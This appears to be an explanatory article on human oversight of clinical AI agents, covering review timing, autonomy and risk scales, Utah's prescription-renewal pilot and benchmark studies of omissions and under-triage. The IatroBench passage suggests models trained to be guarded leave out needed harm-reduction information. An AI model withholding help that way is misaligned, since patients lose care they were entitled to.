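# Human oversight and accountability for AI agents that make medical decisions

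## What a clinical agent decides and when a clinician sees it

A clinical agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out steps of patient care. It may question a patient, look up a medication history, judge how soon someone needs a doctor, or send a prescription to a pharmacy. Hospitals have used advisory software for decades, but normally a clinician read the advice and then decided. A clinical agent can make the decision itself. Human oversight means the arrangements by which a clinician examines what the agent does and can change it. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for the result. Both depend a good deal on when a clinician first sees the decision, if one ever does.

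### From language model to agent

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by predicting the reply one fragment at a time. Older clinical prediction software takes fixed inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and returns a fixed kind of output, such as a 12% risk of stroke. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that the two fail differently. A prediction model can return the wrong probability, while a language model can put a false statement inside a fluent, convincing explanation, where it is harder to spot.

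On its own, a language model only produces text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026) includes a glossary for clinicians that defines an agent as a model inside a "harness", the surrounding software that runs the model repeatedly, gives it information, and controls its permissions and tools. A tool is any outside program the model can call, such as a records database or a pharmacy ordering system. In each cycle, the model receives the current state of the case and proposes a step, the harness carries out that step through a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which may revise its plan. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives the example of an agent instructed to evaluate a patient for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. The agent has to work out which tests to order, in what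 sequence, and how to read the results.

Many agents also have memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text in one call and doesn't retain it afterwards, so the harness may store notes for later steps or visits. Whether to include memory in the definition of an agent is a matter of taste. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has any one of four properties: several steps in which earlier results shape later ones, calls to tools, memory kept across steps, or several modules that divide up the work. A chatbot that only replies to a typed medical question does not qualify. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) also treats memory as optional, and describes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not a capability of the agent. The same agent can run with a doctor checking every case or with nobody checking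 any, so a description of the software does not establish how much oversight there is.

Checking an agent's output is harder than checking a chatbot's answer. Kantor explains that the output may depend on dozens, hundreds or thousands of model calls that the user never sees, and that a mistake in an early call can affect everything after it.

### Informing, recommending, acting

An agent informs when it supplies facts without proposing a decision, such as explaining what a drug is for. It recommends when it proposes a decision that a person still has to adopt. It acts when its output changes the patient's care with no further human step, such as when it renews a prescription and sends it straight to the pharmacy. An agent's autonomy level is what it is allowed to do by itself.

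The distinction between recommending and acting works well when an agent advises a doctor, but poorly when it advises a patient. Suppose someone at home with chest pain late on a Friday reads on a screen that the problem can wait until Monday. Although this is formally advice, for oversight purposes the agent might as well have acted, because no clinician reviews the advice before the patient follows it.

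That judgement is an example of triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. Under-triage means judging a patient's condition less urgent than it is, and over-triage means judging it more urgent. Under-triage of a heart attack can kill, while over-triage of heartburn usually means an evening in an emergency department and a place in the queue that somebody else needed. Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. An agent that sent every caller to hospital would never under-triage but would have no practical use, so neither rate means much without the other.

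### Four times at which a clinician can look

The oversight level is how much of the agent's work a clinician examines, and whether they do so before or after the decision takes effect. Under live supervision, a clinician follows the agent's exchange with the patient as it happens and can step in. Under prior review, the agent finishes its work, but nothing reaches the patient or the pharmacy until a clinician approves it. Under retrospective review, the decision takes effect first and a clinician examines it later, perhaps that evening or in a monthly sample. With no review, the agent may still hand some cases to a clinician, which is called escalation, but it selects them by its own rules.

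Most writing on the subject describes a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but authors define these terms differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) puts a human in the loop when they give real-time feedback to guide or correct the system, and on the loop when they supervise a low-risk system, such as one that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. Baum and Laux, whose scheme *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts, put the human in the loop if the process could not produce an output without them. The human is on the loop if the process could do so but they can prevent, modify or override the output, either at the time or later. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) uses "out of the loop" for any system with limited or no real-time oversight.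 Read literally, that includes an agent even if a doctor reads every one of its decisions the next morning.

| Timing | When the clinician looks | Usual loop label |
|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | During the exchange with the patient | In the loop; on the loop for Baum and Laux |
| Prior review | After the agent decides, before the decision takes effect | In the loop |
| Retrospective review | After the decision has taken effect | On the loop; out of the loop for Bisson and colleagues |
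| No review | Only if the agent escalates the case | Out of the loop |

On Baum and Laux's account, a clinician who must approve every output is part of the production process, and approving is not yet oversight in the full sense, especially when it has become routine. That seems too strong, since an attentive clinician can stop a bad prescription before the patient takes it and a retrospective reviewer cannot. But it is a fair warning about the label "human in the loop", which can apply even when the person who had to approve an output never looked at it.

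### One renewal under each timing

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat takes apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent clots that could form in her heart and cause a stroke. Three weeks ago she spent two nights in hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. Now her tablets are running out, and she asks a clinical agent to renew them. She does not mention the bleed, perhaps because she assumes the hospital has passed on that information.

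Doctors have raised this danger about a real service. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the family physician Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, points out that an AI system there may renew blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops ulcers or other causes of internal bleeding. Refusing the renewal is also unsafe, because stopping apixaban abruptly raises the risk of a stroke. A clinician has to weigh the risks of bleeding and stroke for this woman, so the agent should escalate the request.

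Whether it does depends on what information it has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a dispensing record, which lists the medicines that pharmacies have supplied, with a full health record, which may also hold laboratory results and hospital discharge summaries. The full record may include a note that a doctor stopped a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data. Suppose the agent has only the dispensing record and the woman's answers.

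A clinician supervising the conversation live may notice that the agent has not asked about hospital stays, and ask while the patient is still there to answer. This is the main advantage of live supervision, but it depends on the clinician thinking of the question.

With prior review, the clinician receives a short summary that lists apixaban, the usual dose, regular refills and no reported problems. Every item is accurate, but the bleed is missing. A clinician who reads only the summary will probably approve, while one who opens the hospital record or phones the patient will find the bleed before the pharmacy dispenses any tablets.

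Retrospective review happens later but can start from the same incomplete summary. Patients usually take apixaban twice a day, so by a review three days after she starts the new supply, she would probably have taken about six doses. A reviewer who has the hospital record can still phone her and limit the harm, but retrospective review is better suited to finding patterns across cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example in which a radiologist overrides a single faulty output, while a clinical safety officer studies trends across many, and a committee may then restrict the tool to certain patients. Similarly, a reviewer who found four renewals issued soon after hospital bleeds could have the agent's questions rewritten before a fifth such patient asked for a renewal.

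If no clinician reviews the renewal, safety depends mainly on the agent's screening questions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed in May 2026 that the renewal agent screen each apixaban request for unusual bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, coughing up blood, prolonged bleeding from small injuries, new use of aspirin or anti-inflammatory painkillers, and recent or planned invasive procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These are good questions and might well reveal the bleed, but they might also miss it. Her ulcer has stopped bleeding, so she could truthfully report no symptoms today, and she may not think of the camera examination in hospital as an invasive procedure. The proposal also called for current laboratory values on file and a physician visit at about day 90, both of which would help if the questions missed the bleed.

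*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) quotes Jaiswal and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Much the same is true of clinicians. An early review leaves time to stop the renewal, but the reviewer needs the right information to see that it should be stopped. A doctor who reads the hospital record a day late may find a problem that a doctor who approved a summary in advance could not have noticed.

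### Why clinicians are looking later, or less

The case for letting an agent's decisions take effect without prior review starts from a shortage of clinicians. Supporters say AI renewals will save patients money and time, particularly in rural areas with few physicians, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also names provider shortages and cost barriers as the problems the state's pilot addresses. A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Some of these adults realistically could not get a prescription renewed without an agent.

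The Office also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. But that figure includes people who stop for any reason, even if they still have medicine at home, and the Office does not estimate how many of the deaths quicker renewals would prevent.

Review also takes time. If a physician must review every decision before it takes effect, the number of patients a service can handle is limited by the number of physicians it can pay. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, the company behind Utah's renewal agent, told the Associated Press that handing over routine tasks could let doctors manage thousands more patients. That seems unlikely if they must also approve each decision. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) lists a rising burden of verification among the problems that may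 gradually build up as clinical AI spreads.

Supporters add that the review patients would lose is often not very thorough already. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of refill requests with only a limited look at recent tests, and that most states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history when they cannot reach the prescriber. The Office acknowledges that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are scarce. It also acknowledges weaknesses in its comparison. An emergency doctor without records can still examine the patient, a local pharmacist may remember the patient, and changes since the last visit matter most in the long-term illnesses these renewals treat.

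Smith objects because, when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. The American Medical Association has warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. In the same article, Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose template is the basis for many state bills to license AI medical services, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Meier may be right about some of the motives, but doctors who worry about their income can still be right about a medical risk such as an ulcer.

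Much of the disagreement is over what to compare the agent with. An unreviewed prescription renewal looks reckless compared with the care of an attentive physician who has the full record, but it may be an improvement if the alternative is a clinician rushing through a queue or a patient running out of tablets. Prospective studies in routine care could show which comparison fits which patients, but Ardic finds that such evidence is still relatively limited.

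Practice in late 2026 remains mostly cautious, and Yang and colleagues describe most current deployments as human-supervised. Utah is testing how far that supervision can be reduced. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that four pilots were under way by October, one of them designed to move in stages from prior review to none. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that when the state opened a path for AI to issue first prescriptions, for acne, it still required doctors to review every case.

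## Scales for how much human oversight an agent needs

Anyone who plans to withdraw supervision in stages, as Utah does, needs names for the stages, and several groups have published scales that might supply them. Most number their levels upwards from 0 or 1, but the numbers mean different things, so a hospital learns almost nothing from a vendor who calls an agent "level 3" without naming the scale. At the American Medical Association's Level III, software starts treatment unless a doctor stops it. At level 3 of a scale for testing medical language models, an agent may only draft an order and wait for a signature. On another scale, "R3" refers to the harm an error could do.

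### The American Medical Association's billing categories

The oldest of these scales comes from medical billing. The American Medical Association maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that American clinicians use to report their services to insurers. *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts software into three categories by its output and the role of that output in care.

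Assistive software provides relevant clinical data without deriving a score or drawing a conclusion, so a physician has to interpret the data. Augmentative software derives something new from its inputs, such as a risk score, that contributes to managing the patient. A sum or average of the inputs does not count as new. Autonomous software also interprets the result, without a physician taking part at the time.

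The autonomous category has three levels:

- At Level I, the software recommends a definite diagnosis or a specific treatment, and a physician must judge whether to adopt or reject it.
- At Level II, the software must leave "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action", for example by sending an alert first.
- At Level III, the software starts managing the patient by itself and continues unless a physician intervenes.

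"Autonomous" is a confusing word for Level I, where a doctor still makes every decision. The AMA uses "automatically" only to describe how the algorithm gets from input to output, so a product can correctly be called autonomous even when a doctor approves everything it proposes.

The revision matters most at Level III. The 2025 edition of the AMA's *Appendix S* required only that a physician who disagreed with a Level III system take the initiative to contest it. The new wording also calls for physicians to oversee the system and review its performance, typically over several interventions. This amounts to retrospective review, although the AMA does not specify how often it should happen.

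The categories exist mainly to help people write and assess applications for new billing codes. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* (2026), the panel has accepted 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021. The AMA also expects the categories to help physicians understand how much oversight an algorithm needs. Categories designed for billing may not be well suited to that purpose, and they do not determine what oversight the law requires.

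### Scales of what the agent may do

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by level of autonomy so that testing can match what each system is allowed to do. At L0, a system only informs. It can explain what an MRI scan is but gives no advice about a particular patient. At L1, it reorganises information, for instance by extracting the medication list from a discharge note. At L2, it supports decisions, so it may recommend an MRI for a given patient but cannot call tools or change the record. At L3, it can gather earlier results, draft the MRI order and queue it for a clinician to sign.

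Under this scale, the evidence required changes with the level. An L0 system's answers need to be accurate, complete and readable. At L1, testers should check how much of the source the system captured and whether each item traces back to it. At L2, they need evidence that the system's confidence matches its accuracy, and a count of how often it recommends something the patient should not have. At L3, they must verify every tool call and every detail of an order, and keep a record that would let someone reconstruct a failure later. Each level also has the unsolved problems of the levels below it.

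Ye and colleagues expect later systems to carry out some low-risk steps under a policy approved in advance, without a signature for each step, but their scale has no level for such systems.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) covers agents of every kind, not just medical ones. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and names each level after the user's role:

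- An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any part of it at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. The consultant can ask for changes but may have no way to make them directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants a signature for a consequential action.
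- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a choice separate from its ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. In medicine, this means that an agent's high score on a medical exam is not in itself a reason to remove a doctor's oversight.

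The survey by Xu and colleagues, cited above for its definition of an agent, also includes an autonomy scale. An A0 agent only makes suggestions. An A1 agent produces drafts that a person must approve before they can be used. An A2 agent can act, but only through "gates", which may be automatic policy checks or, for sensitive steps, a person's explicit authorisation. An A3 agent completes multi-step tasks without approval along the way. Xu and colleagues still recommend limiting A3 agents to a restricted set of tasks, supervising them in real time with an immediate stop, keeping complete logs and regularly evaluating their safety.

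### Scales of how much harm an error could do

Xu and colleagues pair their autonomy scale with four risk tiers, based on the worst harm an agent could plausibly cause in its intended use. R0 errors cause administrative trouble, such as a missed appointment or a privacy breach. R1 errors misinform patients without directly determining a clinical decision. R2 errors may influence diagnosis, triage or treatment, even if a clinician signs off. R3 errors may cause immediate harm, because the agent intervenes directly or the decision is urgent.

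Rating agents on both autonomy and risk is a good idea, but the survey's table of recommended controls has gaps. It pairs A3 autonomy only with R2 and R3, the two most dangerous tiers, and has no entry for an agent that acts alone on low-risk work, where full autonomy would worry people least. It also omits the combination of A2 and R0, which the survey elsewhere assigns to hospital administration agents.

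Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in a comment article in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, also propose four tiers, this time for uses of language models in clinical practice:

| Tier | Examples | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Patient education, scheduling, billing queries | Local procedures, and human sign-off before anything goes outside the organisation |
| Moderate | Record summaries, symptom checkers, drug interaction warnings | A clinician confirms each output before it enters care |
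| High | Individual treatment recommendations, triage support in telehealth | Formal clinical validation, approval by several disciplines, continuous monitoring |
| Critical | Autonomous diagnosis or prescribing | No routine use without extensive regulatory approval, safety trials and real-time human override |

The boundaries between tiers are debatable. A symptom checker that gives patients preliminary triage advice is rated moderate risk, while triage support before a remote consultation is rated high risk, although a patient using the symptom checker at home may have less protection. The critical tier includes both autonomous prescribing and research on patient datasets, where the likely harm is to privacy. A hospital is unlikely to supervise these two uses in the same way.

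### The apixaban renewal on every scale

Under Utah's plan, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to pharmacies, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, according to the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems. In the second group, a prescription for the woman who asked for more apixaban three weeks after a bleeding ulcer could reach the pharmacy before a physician reviewed it.

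| Scale | What it measures | Renewal with prior review | Renewal with retrospective review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | What the output is and, at the autonomous levels, when a physician can intervene | Autonomous, Level I | Autonomous, Level III |
| Ye and colleagues | What the agent may do | L3 | Above the top of the scale |
| Feng and colleagues | How far the user takes part | Approver, with the clinician as user | Observer, with the clinician as user |
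| Xu and colleagues, autonomy | What the agent may do, and through which gates | A1 | A2 or A3 |
| Xu and colleagues, risk | How bad and how direct an error would be | R2 | R3 |
| Mohammad and colleagues | How bad an error would be | High | Critical |

The AMA's levels fit the renewal fairly well if "eligible for renewal" counts as a classification the software derives. Level II would require a delay, perhaps an hour, before the pharmacy receives the agent's decision, so that a physician could cancel it. Utah's plan goes straight from approval before the renewal to review after it. If that review later stopped, the renewal would no longer meet the AMA's description of Level III, which is the highest level.

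The scale of Ye and colleagues does not cover an agent whose decisions are reviewed retrospectively. The closest case they describe is a future system that carries out low-risk steps approved in advance, but a blood thinner for someone who has just had a bleeding ulcer is not low-risk.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here means the patient. Read literally, their scale would rate a renewal agent as less autonomous if it consulted the patient at every step, even if no doctor reviewed its work. The table puts the clinician in the user's place, which is a natural adaptation for medicine but not one they propose. Even then, the "observer" role fits only loosely, because a clinician who reviews decisions afterward can phone the patient and change the prescription, whereas the scale's observer can intervene only by switching off the agent.

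On the autonomy scale of Xu and colleagues, the agent is at A2 if automatic screening questions count as a gate. But their controls for A2 also require a person to authorise high-risk actions, so anyone who considers this renewal high-risk would have to call the agent A3 or say that it is an A2 agent without the proper controls.

In the table, both risk scales move the renewal up a tier when the doctor looks later, even though the bleed is equally dangerous whoever signs the prescription. Xu and colleagues combine the severity of harm with its directness, and Mohammad and colleagues put prescribing in the critical tier when it is autonomous. The tiers are therefore awkward to use for deciding how much review a task needs, since adding review lowers the tier. A hospital would do better to grade the harm as if no one were checking, and then choose how much review to require.

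The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page calls routine renewals "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics". Administrative work belongs at R0, or in the low tier of Mohammad and colleagues, who put autonomous prescribing in their highest tier. The Office is describing the ordinary renewal, in which the agent repeats a doctor's earlier decision and nothing has changed, whereas Mohammad and colleagues are grading what could happen when something has changed. The higher tier is more sensible for apixaban, and the Office's proposed screening questions about black stools and unusual bruising suggest that it also sees renewing this drug as more than administrative work.

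### Time, information and authority

A reviewer needs enough time to think, the relevant facts and the power to change the outcome. Of these three, the scales cover power best. Feng and colleagues distinguish between taking over the agent's work, asking for changes, approving it and switching the agent off. The AMA distinguishes a physician who must act to start a treatment from one who must act to stop it.

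The scales barely address how much time clinicians need for review. The AMA's "reasonable opportunity" at Level II could mean an hour or 30 seconds. Xu and colleagues suggest a standard checklist for reviewing high-impact drafts, which would help, but they do not estimate how long a proper review takes or how many drafts one clinician can handle.

Information gets a little more attention. Xu and colleagues want claims to be traceable to their evidence, and Ye and colleagues want a log of the data each agent used. Neither requirement would reveal the woman's ulcer if the agent never had her hospital record. All the scales give the same label to a physician who approves her renewal from a pharmacy summary and one who opens the discharge letter, because both carry out prior review. Utah's phases likewise specify only when a doctor reviews a renewal. In its May 2026 memorandum, months after the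 pilot began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy separately took up whether the agent should need access to the patient's health record.

Yang and colleagues identify unclear oversight standards, autonomy thresholds and escalation rules as the main gap in governing agents that work through several steps with little real-time review. A numbered level does not fill that gap by itself, because someone still has to write down who reviews the agent's work, what they can see, how long they have and what they may change.

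### Labels on paper and supervision in practice

An agent can also be marketed at one level of oversight and used at another. Doctronic's chatbot became known as the system that lets Utah residents skip the doctor's office. But the Associated Press reported that in July 2026, about six months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing all of its refill orders, and the company expected to move to full automation soon. The company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts only 12 months.

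For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use AI in healthcare. They interviewed each person by video for 45 to 60 minutes between August and December 2025, and found participants partly through referrals from earlier ones. They used grounded theory, building categories from what participants said instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. They recruited until new interviews stopped producing new categories, and ended with 67 codes for 577 pages of transcript.

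Nearly every participant said that current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One clinical AI researcher called them "0% autonomous". Another participant described an assistant that helps clinicians program deep brain stimulators, which are implants that treat movement disorders. The assistant cut the clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Participants thought agents worked best in documentation, billing and insurers' prior authorisation, where mistakes do less harm. They attributed the agents' limits to safety, regulation and liability as well as to the technology.

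Developers tended to use "agentic" to mean planning, memory and tool use, while people closer to clinics used it to mean automating a workflow with definite steps. A professor of medicine joked that people said agents would do in 2025 whatever language models could not do in 2024, and that "agentic systems" would do in 2026 whatever agents could not do in 2025.

The study is decent evidence that practice in late 2025 was narrower than vendors' marketing suggested, but it has limits. The researchers relied on interviews and did not observe any system in use. Most participants were researchers, students or executives, and only two, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, were listed as clinical end users. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also write that autonomy in deployment is decreasing, which a single round of interviews cannot show. The last interviews took place in December 2025, the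 month before Utah's pilot began, so their finding that fully autonomous clinical systems do not exist should be read as of that month.

Xu and colleagues reached a similar result from the literature, finding no fully autonomous deployment among 223 studies. But their search ended in October 2025. Only six of the studies reported pilot deployments, and another six were prospective studies with patients. Most of the rest tested agents on benchmarks or in simulations, so there was no deployment to classify.

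An agent can also get less oversight than its level implies when physicians approve orders they have barely read. Ye and colleagues warn that busy clinicians accept too many suggestions when signing off, and Feng and colleagues leave "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for their approver level. In discussing developers' safety tests, Feng and colleagues also observe that an agent that needs one simple approval to do something risky is about as dangerous as one that needs none.

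Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and setting. Testers would first run the agent alone, then add human help step by step until it reached a set success rate, and record how much help it needed. This would show whether an agent needs more help than its developer admits, but not whether a doctor would supervise it attentively, because the standby user in the test has nothing else to do.

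### One agent, several tasks

A single conversation about apixaban, a blood thinner, can include every level of Ye and colleagues' scale. The agent explains what the drug is for (L0), extracts the refill dates (L1), advises on a missed dose (L2) and drafts the renewal (L3). If the hospital labels the agent by its riskiest task, as Xu and colleagues' worst-harm rule implies, a clinician may have to approve even basic explanations of the drug. Labeling the agent by its typical task gives the dangerous renewals too little attention.

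The risk of a task can depend on the setting. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (2026) assigns risk tiers by the consequences of an error, whether it can be reversed and how much human judgement the task needs, so the same output may be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another. A participant interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues similarly said that a follow-up visit in primary care may allow a correction that an emergency department often cannot make.

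So the label should apply to a task in a stated setting and for stated patients. The AMA comes close to this because it classifies outputs and their role in care, and one product could have several outputs. For prescription renewals, apixaban and a hay fever tablet would need separate decisions, and apixaban might need another for people who have recently been in hospital.

Labelling by task also accommodates the best argument against universal review, that an agent can safely act alone if its job is narrow enough. The AMA's 2025 edition gives retinal imaging as its example of an autonomous service, where no physician needs to interpret the images or write the report. Feng and colleagues accept that even an agent with modest abilities can run unattended on simple, well-defined work, and add that people who intervene in something they do not understand may make the result worse. Requiring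 a signature for every such task would take clinicians' time away from cases like that of the woman with the ulcer.

The argument is sound, but "narrow" has to describe the information a decision depends on as well as the action. A retinal photograph contains most of the information software needs to interpret it, and the software's output is a finding, so someone still has to decide on treatment. Renewing a prescription looks just as narrow because the drug, dose and patient are the same as last time. But whether the renewal is safe depends on what has happened to the patient since, including any hospital stay whose records the agent may not be able to read.

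## The errors that review has to catch

An agent that renews apixaban for a woman with a recent bleeding ulcer may have reasoned correctly from incomplete information. Agents also make mistakes with the facts they do have, such as leaving out a test, missing an emergency or stating something untrue. A clinician who reads the agent's work can easily see some of these mistakes, but others leave no trace in it.

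Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests on written cases, where the right answer is known and no patient can be harmed. These tests become outdated quickly, so it matters which models the researchers used.

### Leaving out what the patient needs

A missing test or warning is harder to notice than a wrong one, because the rest of the plan may be sensible. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; updated July 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of such errors. NOHARM is a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, based on 100 written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, ten in each of ten specialties. The researchers changed details to protect the patients' identities.

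The researchers listed many plausible actions for each case, 4,249 in all, and three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1 to 3 is an error of commission, and failing to recommend one rated 7 to 9 is an error of omission. An error is severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical search tools did best. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice, but an agent that replaces a doctor should meet a higher standard.

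One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, protective drugs beforehand and checks every 15 minutes. Gemini's plan leaves out GPT-5.5's first instruction, to cancel the next dose, but its many precautions make it look cautious.

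Wu and colleagues found that general-purpose models improved when the prompt asked for a complete answer, which suggests that they often omit information they could have supplied. The scoring may exaggerate the problem. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the model only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect in a short reply. The percentages describe potential harm in selected cases and do not estimate how many real patients would be injured.

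A model's omissions can also depend on the subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus model averaged 0. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several of the benchmark's "golden hour" scenarios. A possible reason is that developers train models to be guarded about certain subjects, which leads them to leave things out.

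### Deciding without enough information

Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, it can produce a confident plan from an incomplete history as easily as from a full one. *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) tested this with simulated headache patients. A program assigned each patient one of 33 diagnoses and matching symptoms, and a small language model answered a doctor's scripted questions as the patient. The researchers could remove up to 80% of the history by cutting the number of questions.

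With a full history, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses 97.5% of the time. The researchers also asked whether each patient needed a brain scan or a lumbar puncture (taking fluid from the spine), and the models could answer that it was inappropriate to decide yet. GPT-5.2 gave that answer in 5.2% of decisions with a full history and in only 13.8% when four-fifths of the history was missing. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 3.5% and 7.2%. GPT-5.2 also listed about 5.3 possible diagnoses no matter how much of the history was missing.

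The consequences were worst for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. A patient's need for a lumbar puncture depends partly on whether 12 hours have passed since the headache began. When the transcript did not include this time, both models still gave a definite yes or no. With incomplete histories, they advised against every lumbar puncture these patients needed.

The simulation included as many rare emergencies as common headaches, so its error rates would not apply in an ordinary clinic. The models also received a finished transcript and could not question the patient. An agent that conducts the interview could ask when the headache started, but only if it treats a missing onset time as a reason to delay its decision.

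### Judging an emergency less urgent than it is

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, including how soon to see a clinician. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether friends or family had commented on the symptoms. The product then ran on a version of GPT-5-mini.

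In the best-known result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to an emergency department. Those 64 responses covered only four cases, which involved either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, there was no under-triage in 128 responses. The system also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, mostly by recommending a routine appointment.

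One explanation given with the asthma answers included the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of inadequate breathing. The advice still fell short of emergency care, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences. A reviewer could catch that error by reading the explanation, but not by seeing only "within 24–48 hours".

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reran one version of each of the 60 cases on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did not test ChatGPT Health.

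| How the researchers presented the four emergencies | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by choosing one of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer in free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer with one letter | 21% |

Every free-text "miss" was advice to get care the same day, which the graders had to score as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had nothing closer. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers were conditional, such as advice to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was above a certain level. The physician who audited the grading also thought the emergency department was not the only defensible answer for the asthma patient.

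So 52% is a poor estimate of how often AI misses emergencies in general. But in the replication, when the asthma case contained only symptoms, most answers in every format still recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. And an agent that acts is in much the same position as a model that has to choose one multiple-choice answer. If it books appointments, it must turn "go now if your glucose is high" into a single booking, even for a patient who has no glucose meter.

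Models can also under-triage because they settle on an early impression. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient, presented a portion at a time. It measured agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and larger errors lower the score more. Given the complete medical record, Opus 4.6 scored 0.70. When the models could choose when to decide, the best scored 0.295 on a sample of 50 conversations. Three emergency clinicians scored at least 0.887 on the same conversations, and they tended to wait longer before deciding.

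When the researchers then deleted the opening exchange, in which the patient gives the main complaint, the models' performance changed at every later stage. Deleting later exchanges made almost no difference, even though Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could both list warning signs from those exchanges when asked. Most of the conversations were artificial, but 50 written by clinicians produced the same pattern. The main tests ran with extended reasoning switched off, although switching it on rarely helped.

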